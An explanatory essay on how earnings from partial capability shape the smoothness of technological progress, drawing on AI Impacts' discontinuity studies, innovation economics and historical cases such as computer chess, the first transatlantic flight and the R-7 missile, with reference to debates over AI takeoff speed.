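# How incremental commercial payoff shapes the smoothness of capability progress

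## Capability, payoff and what counts as a jump

Some technologies find buyers while they are still slow, fragile or inaccurate, and each improvement brings in a little more money. For example, a machine translation program that can translate a restaurant menu well enough to order from already has users, and its makers can earn something from each gain in accuracy. Other technologies earn almost nothing until they reach a certain level of performance, and a great deal after that. This difference may affect how much firms invest along the way, how steadily performance rises and how large the sudden advances are. If weak versions of a technology already sell, should one expect strong versions to arrive gradually?

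People who study the future of artificial intelligence are particularly interested in this question because gradual progress would let developers find and correct faults in weak systems before much stronger ones appear. After a sudden leap, safeguards would have to work on a system far more capable than any their designers had tested.

### Capability, value and the payoff curve

A capability metric measures what a technology can do, such as the speed of an aircraft, the range of a gun, or a program's score on a set of tasks. A value metric measures what that ability is worth to users after costs, for example revenue or the cost of a unit of service. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists several metrics for the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton. They include the cotton a gin can clean per minute in a laboratory, the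 cotton a worker cleans per day, and the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton. The first is a capability metric and the last is a value metric. A new gin that runs twice as fast but costs far more to build and operate could set a speed record without improving the cost per dollar of output.

*Discontinuous progress in history*, a later write-up by AI Impacts, divides metrics more finely. "Features" are desirable but not the main point of the activity, such as the size of a ship. "Performance proxies" come close to measuring the main point, such as cotton ginned per person per day. "Value proxies" also account for costs, as the real price of books does. Features and performance proxies are both capability metrics, but a feature can have little to do with anything a buyer pays for.

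Even when buyers pay for a capability, equal improvements in it may not be worth the same amount at every level. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) noted that progress in machine translation seemed to have slowed when measured in percentage accuracy. But one more point of accuracy arguably adds much more usefulness to a program that is already 90% accurate than to one that is 30% accurate. Usefulness can therefore grow faster even while accuracy gains slow.

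The payoff curve shows how much a technology earns at each level of capability. Suppose capability is scored from 0 to 100 and the whole market is worth about $100 million a year. On a proportional curve, each additional point adds $1 million a year. On an S-shaped curve, earnings rise slowly at first, then steeply, then level off as the market fills. One such curve, in millions of dollars a year, is 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−(c − 50)/10)), where c is the score. On a threshold curve, the technology earns $1 million a year at any score below 70 and $100 million a year at 70 or above.

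| Capability score | Proportional ($ million a year) | S-shaped ($ million a year) | Threshold at 70 ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 40 | 40 | 27 | 1 |
| 60 | 60 | 73 | 1 |
| 80 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

Suppose a firm with a capability score of 40 could pay for research that would raise its score to 60. The extra 20 points would bring in $20 million a year on the proportional curve, $46 million on the S-shaped curve and nothing on the threshold curve. A technology has an incremental payoff where each small gain in capability earns a little more money, as it does all along the proportional curve and along most of the S-shaped one. The score of 70 on the threshold curve is a payoff threshold.

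An S-shaped curve and a threshold differ in steepness. If the 10 in the formula becomes a 1, earnings climb from under $1 million at a score of 45 to over $99 million at 55, and a firm at 40 would earn almost nothing more from a small improvement. Real markets can lie anywhere in between, so it is often more useful to ask how much capability separates the first paying customer from the bulk of the market than whether the technology has a threshold.

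Smooth progress in capability can produce a jump in revenue. If the score rises by 5 points a year from zero, revenue on the proportional curve rises by $5 million every year. On the threshold curve, it stays at $1 million until the fourteenth year and then gains $99 million at once. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) illustrates the idea with boats. Their range may improve continuously, but they cannot reach the next island until that range is long enough. This arithmetic assumes a fixed pace of research, though, and investors who foresee the jump in revenue have a reason to speed research up.

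### Measuring a jump in years

A discontinuity is a single advance that puts a metric far above its past trend. Raw units are no help in comparing a jump in ship tonnage with one in the temperature of superconductors, so AI Impacts converts both into years of progress at the earlier rate. The calculation takes the gain since the last data point, divides it by the past yearly gain, and subtracts the years that actually went by:

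size of the discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past gain per year − years elapsed

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that has been growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group reports discontinuities of at least 10 years and calls those of at least 100 years "large".

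Because of the subtraction, a burst of progress after a long standstill may not count as a discontinuity. If a metric stays flat for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress in one step, the discontinuity is zero. Metrics that start at zero pose a different problem, because their first increase counts as infinitely many years of progress. For example, the number of scooters of a new brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production. AI Impacts excludes such cases and looks for a jump in a broader metric that already had a history, such as transport per dollar. Revenue from a new product needs the same precaution because it always starts at zero.

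Computer chess is a small, clean example of a jump. For decades the Swedish Chess Computer Association played chess programs against one another and published their Elo ratings. The difference between two programs' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Grace found that the best rating rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 points a year. The leading program was rated 2,935 at the end of 2007, and a year later a new program, Deep Rybka 3, led with 3,238. The gain of 303 points equals about six years of progress at the old rate but took one year, so the discontinuity was about five years of progress.

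AI Impacts put this jump at "a bit over five years" and dated it to 2007. Its later case study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, puts it at four years and dates it to 2008. Small choices are enough to produce a gap of that size. If the past rate is taken to be the average yearly gain since 1984, about 57 points, the same 303 points make a jump of a little over four years. Some of the gain also came from faster computers, which the association had moved to at the same time. Grace reports that this change added about 120 points to the average program. Without those points, the jump shrinks to under three years. Two other rating lists that kept their hardware also recorded a large rise when Deep Rybka 3 appeared, so faster computers don't explain the whole jump.

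After reaching this level "five years early", the top rating hardly moved in the years that followed. At the end of 2013 it stood at 3,241, close to the 3,235 it would have reached by gaining a steady 50 points a year from 2007.

### Which trend, and how clear a trend

Every such figure depends on a judgement about how the past trend would have continued. A metric on a linear trend gains the same amount each year, while one on an exponential trend grows by the same percentage. Suppose a metric doubles every five years, from 100 in 1980 to 800 in 1995, and then reaches 3,200 in 2000. Someone who extrapolates exponentially expected 1,600, so they see two doublings in the time of one and record a discontinuity of 5 years. Someone who extrapolates linearly from 1980 to 1995 finds a past gain of about 47 units a year and records a discontinuity of 46 years. The linear method would have recorded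 a jump of 12 years even if the metric had reached only 1,600, although it would simply have kept doubling every five years.

No single scale is the right one for judging whether progress follows a straight line. Grace points out that progress which slows by one measure always accelerates by some other. For example, as a chess program's speed doubles repeatedly, its Elo rating rises linearly while the number of board positions it examines grows exponentially.

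AI Impacts uses rules of thumb to choose the trend against which it measures a jump. Its researchers assume a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly follow something else, treat curves that do not bend upward as linear, and lean towards exponential in doubtful cases. After one surprising advance they keep the old trend; after two in a row they usually accept that a faster period has begun. These rules are sensible, but the results can depend on them. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. On a hyperbolic trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts it only 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on the measure of size. Land speed records contain no jump of more than ten years against a single linear trend, but four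 if one divides the history into several shorter trends. In *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere had the same difficulty with records for travel around the world. Linear extrapolation gave about four discontinuities, but the data plainly followed a curve.

AI Impacts also marks some discontinuities as "robust", which means that a researcher judged by eye, without a statistical test, that the new point clearly departed from an established trend. This confidence is separate from the size of the discontinuity. When a trend is noisy, short or sparse, it is hard to predict where the next point should fall, so even a large miss is not very surprising. The group's figures for book production are fifty or a hundred years apart, so a point can easily land a century ahead of the best guess. The jump in chess falls well short of the ten-year threshold, but it stands out on the graph because the rest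 of the record is so regular.

People can choose a metric that makes progress look more abrupt or more gradual than it was. To guard against contrived jumps, AI Impacts left out obscure metrics and those that nobody was trying to improve. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk who expects abrupt change, objects that progress may look gradual only in retrospect, once people know which metric to graph. A trend is much better evidence that progress was predictable if someone was plotting it before the advance came.

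### Abrupt, fast and soon

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. Writers have long described takeoff as "fast" or "slow", using the words for at least three things: whether progress breaks its trend, how quickly capability rises, and how soon takeoff arrives. Matthew Barnett complained in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) that people who argued for one or the other often turned out, when asked, to mean something quite different from what Barnett had supposed.

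Barnett prefers the word "continuous". *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) defines a continuous takeoff as one that stays roughly in line with an extrapolation of past progress, so that no single project gets far ahead of all earlier ones. Such a takeoff can still be quick, and Barnett's example is the generative adversarial network, a method that trains one program to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. In 2014 these networks made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they made nearly photographic ones. Each paper in between made minor improvements on the last and used more computing power.

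How fast a metric grows doesn't determine whether it jumps. Suppose a metric has doubled every month for years and continues to do so for another twelve months. It grows 4,096-fold in that time, but the discontinuity is zero because every month falls exactly on the trend. Now suppose a metric has grown by 2% a year for a century and then gains 30% in one year. That gain equals about 13 years of growth at the old rate, so after subtracting the year that passed, the discontinuity is about 12 years, which is large enough for AI Impacts to report. These results would be the same whether the growth began next year or a century from now.

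The term "slow takeoff" can lead people to confuse gradual progress with late progress. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected that policymakers would hear the term and assume they had many years. Raemon weakly expects smooth progress to bring powerful systems sooner, because people can use each generation of AI to help build the next, than if AI contributed little to its own development until near the end. Raemon proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Smooth progress can also give some rivals a large lead. Barnett observes that rifles seem to have improved in small steps over decades, yet nations that could manufacture them still had a large advantage over those that could not.

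The size of a "year of progress" also depends on how fast the field moves. Ten years ahead of trend means about 22% above it for a metric that grows by 2% a year, but about a thousand times the trend value for one that doubles every year. If a metric that doubles every year jumped to eight times its trend value, it would be only three years ahead. That is well under the threshold AI Impacts set for its historical cases, yet people who had to deal with the result would hardly call it smooth. For fast-moving technologies, a discontinuity measured in years should therefore also be reported as a multiple of the trend value.

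## How earnings from partial progress smooth a technology's path

When a technology has an incremental payoff, earnings from early versions can help fund better ones. For example, the maker of a translation program that can handle a restaurant menu sells it to travellers, spends part of the income on improving it, and a year later can also sell it to people who want to read foreign letters. Other firms see the rising sales and begin their own research. Each firm looks first for improvements that are cheap to make and easy to sell, so most of these are soon found and put into products.

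Earnings from partial progress make a large jump harder to achieve. Suppose somebody invents a method that translates 90% of sentences correctly. If the field has been neglected, and the best existing program manages 60% and gains one percentage point a year, the new method is worth 30 years of progress at the old rate. If competing firms have already brought the old method to 84%, gaining 3 points a year, the same invention is worth only 2 years. Competition has raised the level the invention must beat, and it has also sped up past progress, so each point of improvement counts for fewer years.

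### Two technologies with the same goal

A small calculation shows how much difference early income can make. Imagine two technologies that will each earn 100 a year once their capability reaches 100. For both, each unit of effort raises capability by one unit, and enthusiasts or public grants supply one unit of effort a year. Firms also put a fifth of each year's revenue into the next year's research. The only difference is that the gradual technology earns an amount equal to its capability each year, while the threshold technology earns nothing until its capability reaches 100.

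The gradual technology gains 1 unit in its first year from the seed effort. It gains 1.2 in the second year, because firms also reinvest a fifth of its revenue of 1, and 1.44 in the third. Each year's gain is 20% larger than the last, so capability after n years is 5 × (1.2ⁿ − 1).

| End of year | Gradual technology: capability and yearly revenue | Threshold technology: capability | Threshold technology: yearly revenue |
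|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 72 | 15 | 0 |
| 17 | 106 | 17 | 0 |
| 99 | goal already reached | 99 | 0 |
| 100 | goal already reached | 100 | 100 |

The gradual technology reaches the goal in about 17 years and the threshold technology in 100. The threshold technology's capability rises by exactly 1 unit a year, but its value jumps from 0 to 100 in a single year. The gradual technology's yearly gains grow by a steady 20% a year, reaching over 18 units in the last year, so anyone who has noticed that growth rate can predict the acceleration.

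Most of the delay comes before the first sale. If a technology earns nothing until it reaches a capability of 10, and from then on earns an amount equal to its capability, it reaches the goal in 21 years. If the first sale comes at 50, it takes 54 years, 50 of them before that sale. The time also depends on the share of revenue that firms reinvest. If they reinvest a tenth instead of a fifth, the gradual technology takes 26 years, and if they reinvest half, it takes 10.

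The calculation leaves out investors who foresee the threshold and could shorten the wait. It also assumes that research delivers capability in small, equal units, although some projects fail and others deliver a lot at once. Reinvestment explains why the gradual technology advances faster, but whether it also advances more smoothly depends on what kinds of projects the earnings encourage.

### Finance, use and competition

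Many companies tie research to sales much as the example assumes. The economist Jacob Schmookler described this as common practice in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962) and gave a reason for it. An improvement costs about the same to develop for a small market as for a large one, but the market share it wins is worth more in the large one. Suppose a project costs $1 million and would win an extra 1% of the market. It would add $500,000 to the company's annual sales if the industry sells $50 million a year, and $5 million if the industry sells $500 million.

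Revenue funds research and is evidence that more research will be profitable. The cash seems to matter most to young firms. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing innovation and growth*, found that research spending at young American high-technology firms depended significantly on cash flow and on money raised by issuing shares, but they found no significant effect at mature firms. The effect on young firms was large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the American research boom of the 1990s.

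However, income from modest products can also pay for attempts at large advances, which may make progress less even. When Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, began to cover prescription drugs, companies already selling suitable drugs received a windfall. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2022), whose study the blog Healthcare Economist (2025) summarises, found that firms with larger windfalls invested more in scientifically novel drugs. They did so because they had more cash, rather than because of the returns they expected from the new drugs.

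Sales also put a technology into the hands of people who discover what is wrong with it. Schmookler conjectured that inventors often notice a problem while using or shopping for a product that costs too much or does too little. If so, the number of people with a reason to improve a product grows with its sales. Use can even lead to new science. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, notes that Carnot, Joule and Rankine did their work on thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, after economical steam engines existed. They did it largely to understand the engine well enough to improve it. The makers of a technology that nobody can use until it is finished learn much less along the way, and they also miss the fall in unit costs that usually comes with production experience.

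Competition encourages firms to release small gains rather than wait for large ones. A firm that waits loses sales in the meantime, and a rival may release the same small gain first. In a survey that Nelson cites, one of the most common reasons companies gave for doing research was that a competitor was doing it.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, set out a simple model of such a race between drug companies. The firm with the best drug for a condition earns all the profit until somebody improves on it. Firms keep joining the race until research only just pays. At that point, yearly research spending equals the leader's yearly profit minus the interest rate times the average cost of an innovation:

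research per year = leader's profit per year − interest rate × average cost of an innovation

Suppose the interest rate is 5% and an innovation takes $100 million of research on average. A drug that earns $25 million a year then attracts $20 million of research a year, enough for an innovation every five years on average. If the profit rises to $45 million, research doubles to $40 million and innovations come every two and a half years. If the profit is below $5 million, nobody does any research.

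Each innovation in this model improves the drug by the same factor, so a larger market brings more frequent steps, not larger ones. The equal step size is an assumption, not a finding about medicine, but the model shows how competition could make progress smoother. Competition also discourages very early research, because a firm that develops a drug long before its market grows can expect a rival to have overtaken it by then.

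### How closely invention follows earnings

Nelson concluded from a survey of the literature that expected profit strongly motivates invention and explains much of the difference in progress between industries. When the psychologist Joseph Rossman asked 710 inventors about their motives, they mentioned love of inventing and the desire to improve things more often than financial gain. But many also said that they would put far less effort into inventing without the chance of a substantial reward, and that their estimates of profit influenced what they worked on.

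Schmookler found that for about a century, the number of American railroad patents rose and fell closely with investment in railroads and with the price of railroad shares, a rough guide to expected profit. In his smoothed figures, share prices peaked in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912.

Investment in railroads seems to have encouraged invention, or both responded to the same business conditions. Schmookler thought it unlikely that good inventions had caused the investment, because patents usually peaked and bottomed out one to three years after investment did. The Patent Office took a year or two to grant a patent, so invention and investment probably moved at about the same time. The roughly 250 railroad inventions that Schmookler listed as especially important did not come before the waves of investment either. He made an exception for the fundamental inventions that had created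 the industry, which had to come first. Inventors outside the United States had made almost all of these.

The connection is weaker across a wide range of industries. In a 1966 book, Schmookler compared up to 23 industries and found that differences in investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in patents on equipment for them. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, repeated the test with the patents of 443 large American corporations and 245 manufacturing industries, and found that investment accounted for about 54% of the variation. Schmookler had found that patents rose in proportion to investment, but in Scherer's data an industry with twice as much investment had only about 60% more patents. Industries' spending on materials accounted for just 15% of the variation in patents on industrial materials.

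Scherer also compared the number of patents that different industries produced, and found that their sales accounted for 24% of the variation. Sales and the kind of technology each industry worked with together accounted for 81%. Organic chemistry and electronics produced many more patents per dollar of sales than weaving or sugar refining did. The same income evidently buys more progress in some fields than in others, whereas the example of the two technologies assumed that progress costs the same in both.

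Correlations of this kind share a weakness, because better products also create larger markets. Acemoglu and Linn avoided much of this problem by looking at changes in market size that drug research did not cause. As the baby boom generation aged between 1970 and 2000, the market shrank for drugs that young people use and grew for drugs that middle-aged people use. Acemoglu and Linn divided drugs into 33 categories and calculated the share of income each age group spent on each category. They held these shares fixed, so only changes in the population and its income could alter the size of a market. Then they compared market size with the number of drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved in each five-year period.

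A 1% larger potential market was associated with about 4% more new drugs, excluding generics (an estimate of 3.8, with a standard error of 1.2). For drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market, which are more radical innovations, the estimate was 3.5, with the same standard error. Actual drug use also rose by about 4% for each 1% that population changes added to the potential market, so new drugs appeared roughly in proportion to the actual market. This makes the large estimates more plausible. The number of drugs with new ingredients responded somewhat more to market size five years later than to current market size, which suggests that companies looked ahead.

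The results held in most of Acemoglu and Linn's checks, but neither estimate remained statistically significant without antibiotics, and the one for all new drugs also lost significance when small categories counted as much as large ones. The study shows more about which diseases companies worked on than about how much research they did in total. Without the controls for changes that affected all drugs, the estimate for new drugs fell from 3.8 to 0.2.

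These studies all count inventions, but none measures how far each one moved the frontier. They are good evidence that expected earnings attract effort, but a field could attract more effort and still advance unevenly. Ashish Sood, who studies how new technologies overtake old ones, found that most technologies improve in spurts after long periods without any gain. For example, gas-discharge lamps did not improve for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. People bought lamps throughout this time, so a paying market does not guarantee steady progress in any one design. But the best lamp available improved more steadily than gas discharge did, because arc discharge kept improving in the meantime.

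### Researchers as a control system

Competition can also make progress look smoother than the arrival of the ideas behind it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues this in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*. Benchmarks are standard tests that researchers use to compare their programs. Greenblatt's example is ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. The best ImageNet score rose quite steadily for years, yet Greenblatt could list only about ten important factors behind the rise, including faster computers.

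Greenblatt's explanation is that researchers act as a control system, which keeps a quantity close to a target, as a thermostat does. They want to beat the current record but gain little from beating it by a wide margin. If a new idea is strong, they can stop tuning their program as soon as it passes the record, and if the idea is weak, they have a reason to add refinements or computing power until it does. Either way, the published score lands slightly above the previous record.

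Greenblatt points to batch normalization, a way of rescaling the signals inside a neural network during training. Greenblatt considers this a large advance because later programs would have been much worse without it. Yet *Batch Normalization* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.82% on ImageNet, against a previous best of 4.94%. (An error means the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses.) Greenblatt infers that the researchers stopped improving their program once they had the record.

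The small gain has other possible explanations. The main purpose of batch normalization was to speed up training, and programs with error rates below 5% had already passed the estimated accuracy of human raters, so there may have been little left to gain. Greenblatt also mentions residual connections, which carry signals past some of a network's layers, as an apparent exception, because they seem to have beaten the record easily and by a large margin.

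A control system of this kind works differently from competition for customers. A company that sells translation has reason to keep improving even after it is barely ahead, because each further gain earns money. Greenblatt therefore warns against assuming that smooth benchmark scores will lead to smooth AI progress when much more money is at stake. Developers who can profit from all of a new idea may use all of it at once.

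One commenter on the post agreed that these incentives add points to the curve but doubted that they prevent jumps. Another argued that the first few key innovations in a technology tend to be abrupt, while later ones are modest. The steps that led to the first aeroplane able to fly more than a few kilometres were large, but airliners now improve only slightly from year to year. On this view, earnings smooth the progress of mature technologies but have little effect on first inventions. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects more gradual change, is about whether AI is more like an early aeroplane or a modern airliner.

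The older literature supports the distinction. Nelson describes a typical pattern in which a burst of improvements follows a basic invention. The improvements speed up as people gain experience, then slow down as the technology approaches its physical limits. Research managers also reported that they could predict the results of improving an existing product fairly well, but not the results of attempting a marked advance.

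In a follow-up post, *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress*, Greenblatt considers other reasons why a well-funded field might advance smoothly. Engineers may work on many parts of a system at once, or there may be many small discoveries each year. A commenter adds that progress varies less as more people search, because their chances of success are largely independent. If researchers make an average of 4 equally important discoveries a year, the number typically varies by about 2, or half the average. If they average 100, it varies by about 10, or a tenth. The commenter also suggests that people make a field's most important discoveries early, partly because they look for them first. But a commenter on Greenblatt's earlier post cautions that a simple and powerful idea can still turn up late, as relativity possibly did in physics.

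Steady growth in spending can produce a smooth curve even when important ideas are rare. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied why developers can now train language models with much less computing power. On a logarithmic scale, two innovations accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023. One was the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing power than an older design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one.

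A single invention like the transformer can keep delivering gains for years as budgets rise, because its advantage grows with scale. The computing power used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, which may explain why efficiency seemed to improve so regularly. The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also found that growth in computing power explains most of the progress at the frontier. If so, steady progress depends heavily on funding and could slow if developers stopped increasing their spending.

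### What the mechanism needs

Earnings can smooth progress only if people recognise that a partial improvement is worth something. Nelson reports that Bell Telephone and General Electric were not interested in radio when it was new, and that established makers of aircraft engines would not work on the jet engine. These companies had money and engineers but did not see the opportunity. Benchmarks and other clear measures help by making even small gains visible.

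Whoever makes an improvement must also be able to keep some of what it earns. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, a patent protects each new drug until somebody invents a better one. If rivals could copy the drug on the first day, the profit would disappear and nobody would pay for the research. The leading firm does no research, because a better drug would only replace its own product. Progress therefore depends on challengers, and protection strong enough to keep them out would stop it. Even a great need for a drug is not enough to attract research if the people who would benefit cannot pay. Acemoglu and Linn cite economist Michael Kremer's argument that this is why companies do too little research on malaria.

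Developers must also be able to pay for each step before it earns anything, which is easier when the steps are small. A young firm may be able to use its sales revenue to fund a year's work on a better menu translator, but not ten years' work on a product that earns nothing until the end.

Finally, the field must have many people trying different approaches. Earnings draw researchers towards improvements that already pay, which can leave few people working on other approaches. Nelson cites a study of fifty important twentieth-century inventions, which found that more than half came from people who were not doing research under a company's direction. Many had little experience in the industry they changed. For example, two musicians invented the colour film Kodachrome, and Kodak bought the rights.

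## What happens when a technology pays only past a threshold

Nobody buys a technology below its payoff threshold, so early sales cannot fund its progress or draw rivals into the field. Such a technology can still jump in capability, through either a surge or a hidden trend. In a surge, investors see the threshold ahead and spend heavily to reach it, and capability rises much faster than before. In a hidden trend, the technology improves at a steady pace for years but cannot compete for the record that people watch because it falls short in some other respect. Once it meets that other requirement, it beats the old record by a wide margin.

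### A surge of effort

AI Impacts illustrates the surge with an imaginary gun. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful when its bullets pass 500 metres a second, but extra speed is otherwise only slightly useful. The best guns reach 100 metres a second. A manufacturer who can reach 500 will earn a hundred times as much for each gun, so manufacturers are willing to add effort until the new gun costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce.

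An old gun might be worth $1,000 to its buyer and cost $900 to make. The new gun is worth $100,000 and may cost $90,000. Both guns provide about $1.11 of value per dollar of cost, but the new gun's bullet is five times as fast. If bullet speed had been rising by 2 metres a second each year, the extra 400 metres a second would equal 200 years of progress at that rate.

In the earlier boat example, value jumped after smooth progress in capability. With the gun, capability jumped while value grew smoothly, because the manufacturers expected the reward and spent most of it in advance. AI Impacts therefore expects steadier progress in things people care about directly, such as economic value, than in technical measures. It calls the argument theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it.

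A surge also changes the earlier example of two technologies. The threshold technology gained 1 unit of capability a year and took a century to reach 100, where it began to earn 100 a year. Suppose a wealthy backer takes over after 40 years and spends 30 a year. The last 60 units then take two years instead of 60, so the technology reaches its threshold in year 42, and the discontinuity is 58 years. If the backer publishes a result halfway through those two years, observers see two jumps of 29 years instead.

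The backer spends 60 and then collects 100 a year. Even at the start, an investor could have bought all 100 units of capability for one year's revenue, so the 40-year wait needs an explanation, and something must have changed by year 40. Perhaps nobody had known where the threshold lay, a war had made the result more urgent, or research had been more expensive than the example assumes.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, describes a world where every possible project gets a little cheaper each year and people start each one as soon as it is worth doing. A project that is a great bargain this year would already have been a good one last year, so somebody would have done it then. No new technology would therefore suddenly be very good value. One might still suddenly be very good, but only if it were also very expensive.

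Rivalry has a similar effect. Like the competing drug companies in Acemoglu and Linn's model, firms pursuing the same prize may together spend most of its value, for example on extra staff and parallel attempts to save time.

### When investors do not respond in time

The gun manufacturers know exactly what lies past the threshold and can pay to reach it, but real investors are often unsure. If manufacturers see only one chance in ten that a faster gun is possible, they will spend about a tenth of what they would if they were certain. If the gun proves possible, it will be worth about ten times what they spent, so value for money will jump along with speed. This gain in value for money disappears when averaged over all such gambles, including the failures. But somebody who follows a single successful technology will still see both measures jump.

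Secrecy can have the same result. If only one firm knows about the opportunity, no rival forces it to spend more than the work requires, so it keeps a large gain. Outsiders don't see the rising budget or the intermediate results, so the advance surprises them even if it took years. An inventor who is right about the threshold may also fail to persuade anyone to lend the money, which delays the technology.

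The gun example also counts development in the cost of each gun. But a manufacturer pays for development only once, and later guns may cost little more to make than the old ones did. If so, value for money also jumps, some years after speed does.

Finally, nobody can invest in reaching a threshold that nobody has imagined. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, as UnHerd recounts, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split its neighbours. Investors could hardly have been setting money aside for a technology that a leading expert on the atom did not expect.

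### A hidden trend

Many contests have an entry requirement unrelated to the quantity they measure. A record for the fastest ocean crossing measures speed, but a vehicle qualifies only if it has enough range to cross. A new technology that still lacks the range can overtake the old one in speed and continue to widen its lead without affecting the record.

If both technologies gain a fixed amount each year, the size of the jump depends on their rates of progress and on how long the gate keeps the newcomer out:

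size of the jump in years = (entry year − overtaking year) × (newcomer's yearly gain ÷ old technology's yearly gain − 1)

In the overtaking year, the newcomer first matches the old technology on the quantity being compared. Its lead then grows each year by the difference between their yearly gains. Dividing that lead by the old technology's yearly gain gives the lead in years of progress at the old rate. For example, suppose the old technology gains 1 unit a year and the newcomer gains 10. If the newcomer passes the threshold at which it pays five years after overtaking, its lead is 45 units, and the jump equals 45 years of progress at the old rate.

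If the new technology starts to pay in the same year it overtakes the old one, there is no jump. It takes over the record, which then rises faster. There is also no jump if both technologies improve at the same rate, because the new one never gets ahead. For technologies that grow by a percentage each year, the same formula works if yearly gains are measured in the logarithm of the metric.

Before the jump, forecasters can observe every term in the formula except the entry year, and they can estimate that year fairly well from the newcomer's progress towards the threshold. They can't predict the jump from the record alone, but they can if they also plot the newcomer's speed and range.

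### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

For eighty years, passenger ships crossed the Atlantic a little faster each decade. Transport Geography's *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* gives the crossing time as more than 10 days when regular steamship services began in the late 1830s and about 6 days by the 1870s. Shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service. By 1909 the record was about 26 knots, or 30 miles an hour.

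In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) gives their speed as 106 knots, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

The official airspeed record rose by an average of 16 miles an hour each year until the mid-1950s, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. Before 1956 it had no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, so aeroplanes did not suddenly become faster in 1919. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, but only for a few hundred feet. AI Impacts estimates that if it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years of progress ahead of ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. Aeroplanes gained speed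 for another 16 years before they had the range to make the crossing.

The figures from AI Impacts imply that ships had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year. The Wrights' machine flew at about 26 knots in 1903 and Alcock and Brown's at 106 knots in 1919, a gain of 5 knots a year. If aeroplanes overtook ships in about 1903, the formula gives a jump of 16 × (5 ÷ 0.22 − 1), or about 350 years. The close match with 351 doesn't test the formula, since both calculations use the speed of the 1919 flight. But the formula does show that each year in which aeroplanes lacked the range added more than 20 years to the jump.

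Aircraft could not avoid the threshold by stopping to refuel. Two weeks before Alcock and Brown's nonstop flight, a US Navy flying boat had crossed the Atlantic from New York to Plymouth with six stops. The trip took 23 days, far longer than by ship.

Before the First World War, observers could have forecast a large jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings. In February 1914 Karl Ingold flew 1,056 miles nonstop at about 65 miles an hour. That was more than half the distance from Newfoundland to Ireland, at more than twice the speed of the best liner. By that summer the distance record was about 1,180 miles, eight times the 1909 record, and if it had kept growing at that rate it would have reached the necessary 1,900 miles in little more than a year. Even assuming that the first aeroplane to cross would fly no faster than Ingold, observers would have predicted a jump of about 130 years of progress.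 The war delayed the crossing and gave aeroplanes time to become faster, so the actual jump was larger.

Some people did expect the crossing. In April 1913 the *Daily Mail*, a London newspaper, offered £10,000 for the first flight across the Atlantic in under 72 hours. That required an average of only about 26 miles an hour, slower than a fast liner, so the difficulty was clearly range, not speed. Several teams competed when the contest reopened after the war. The aircraft company Vickers replaced the bomb racks of one of its bombers with extra fuel tanks, and Alcock and Brown won the prize in it. A small surge of effort therefore helped decide when the Atlantic was first crossed, but most of the gain in range had built up before a crossing was possible.

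### The intercontinental missile

Aeroplanes then held the record until August 1957, when the Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental missile, the R-7. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at about 10,000 knots, against 288 knots for the fastest earlier aeroplane in its data. The time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. AI Impacts is unsure of the missile's exact speed but estimates the discontinuity at about 500 years, and at least 100.

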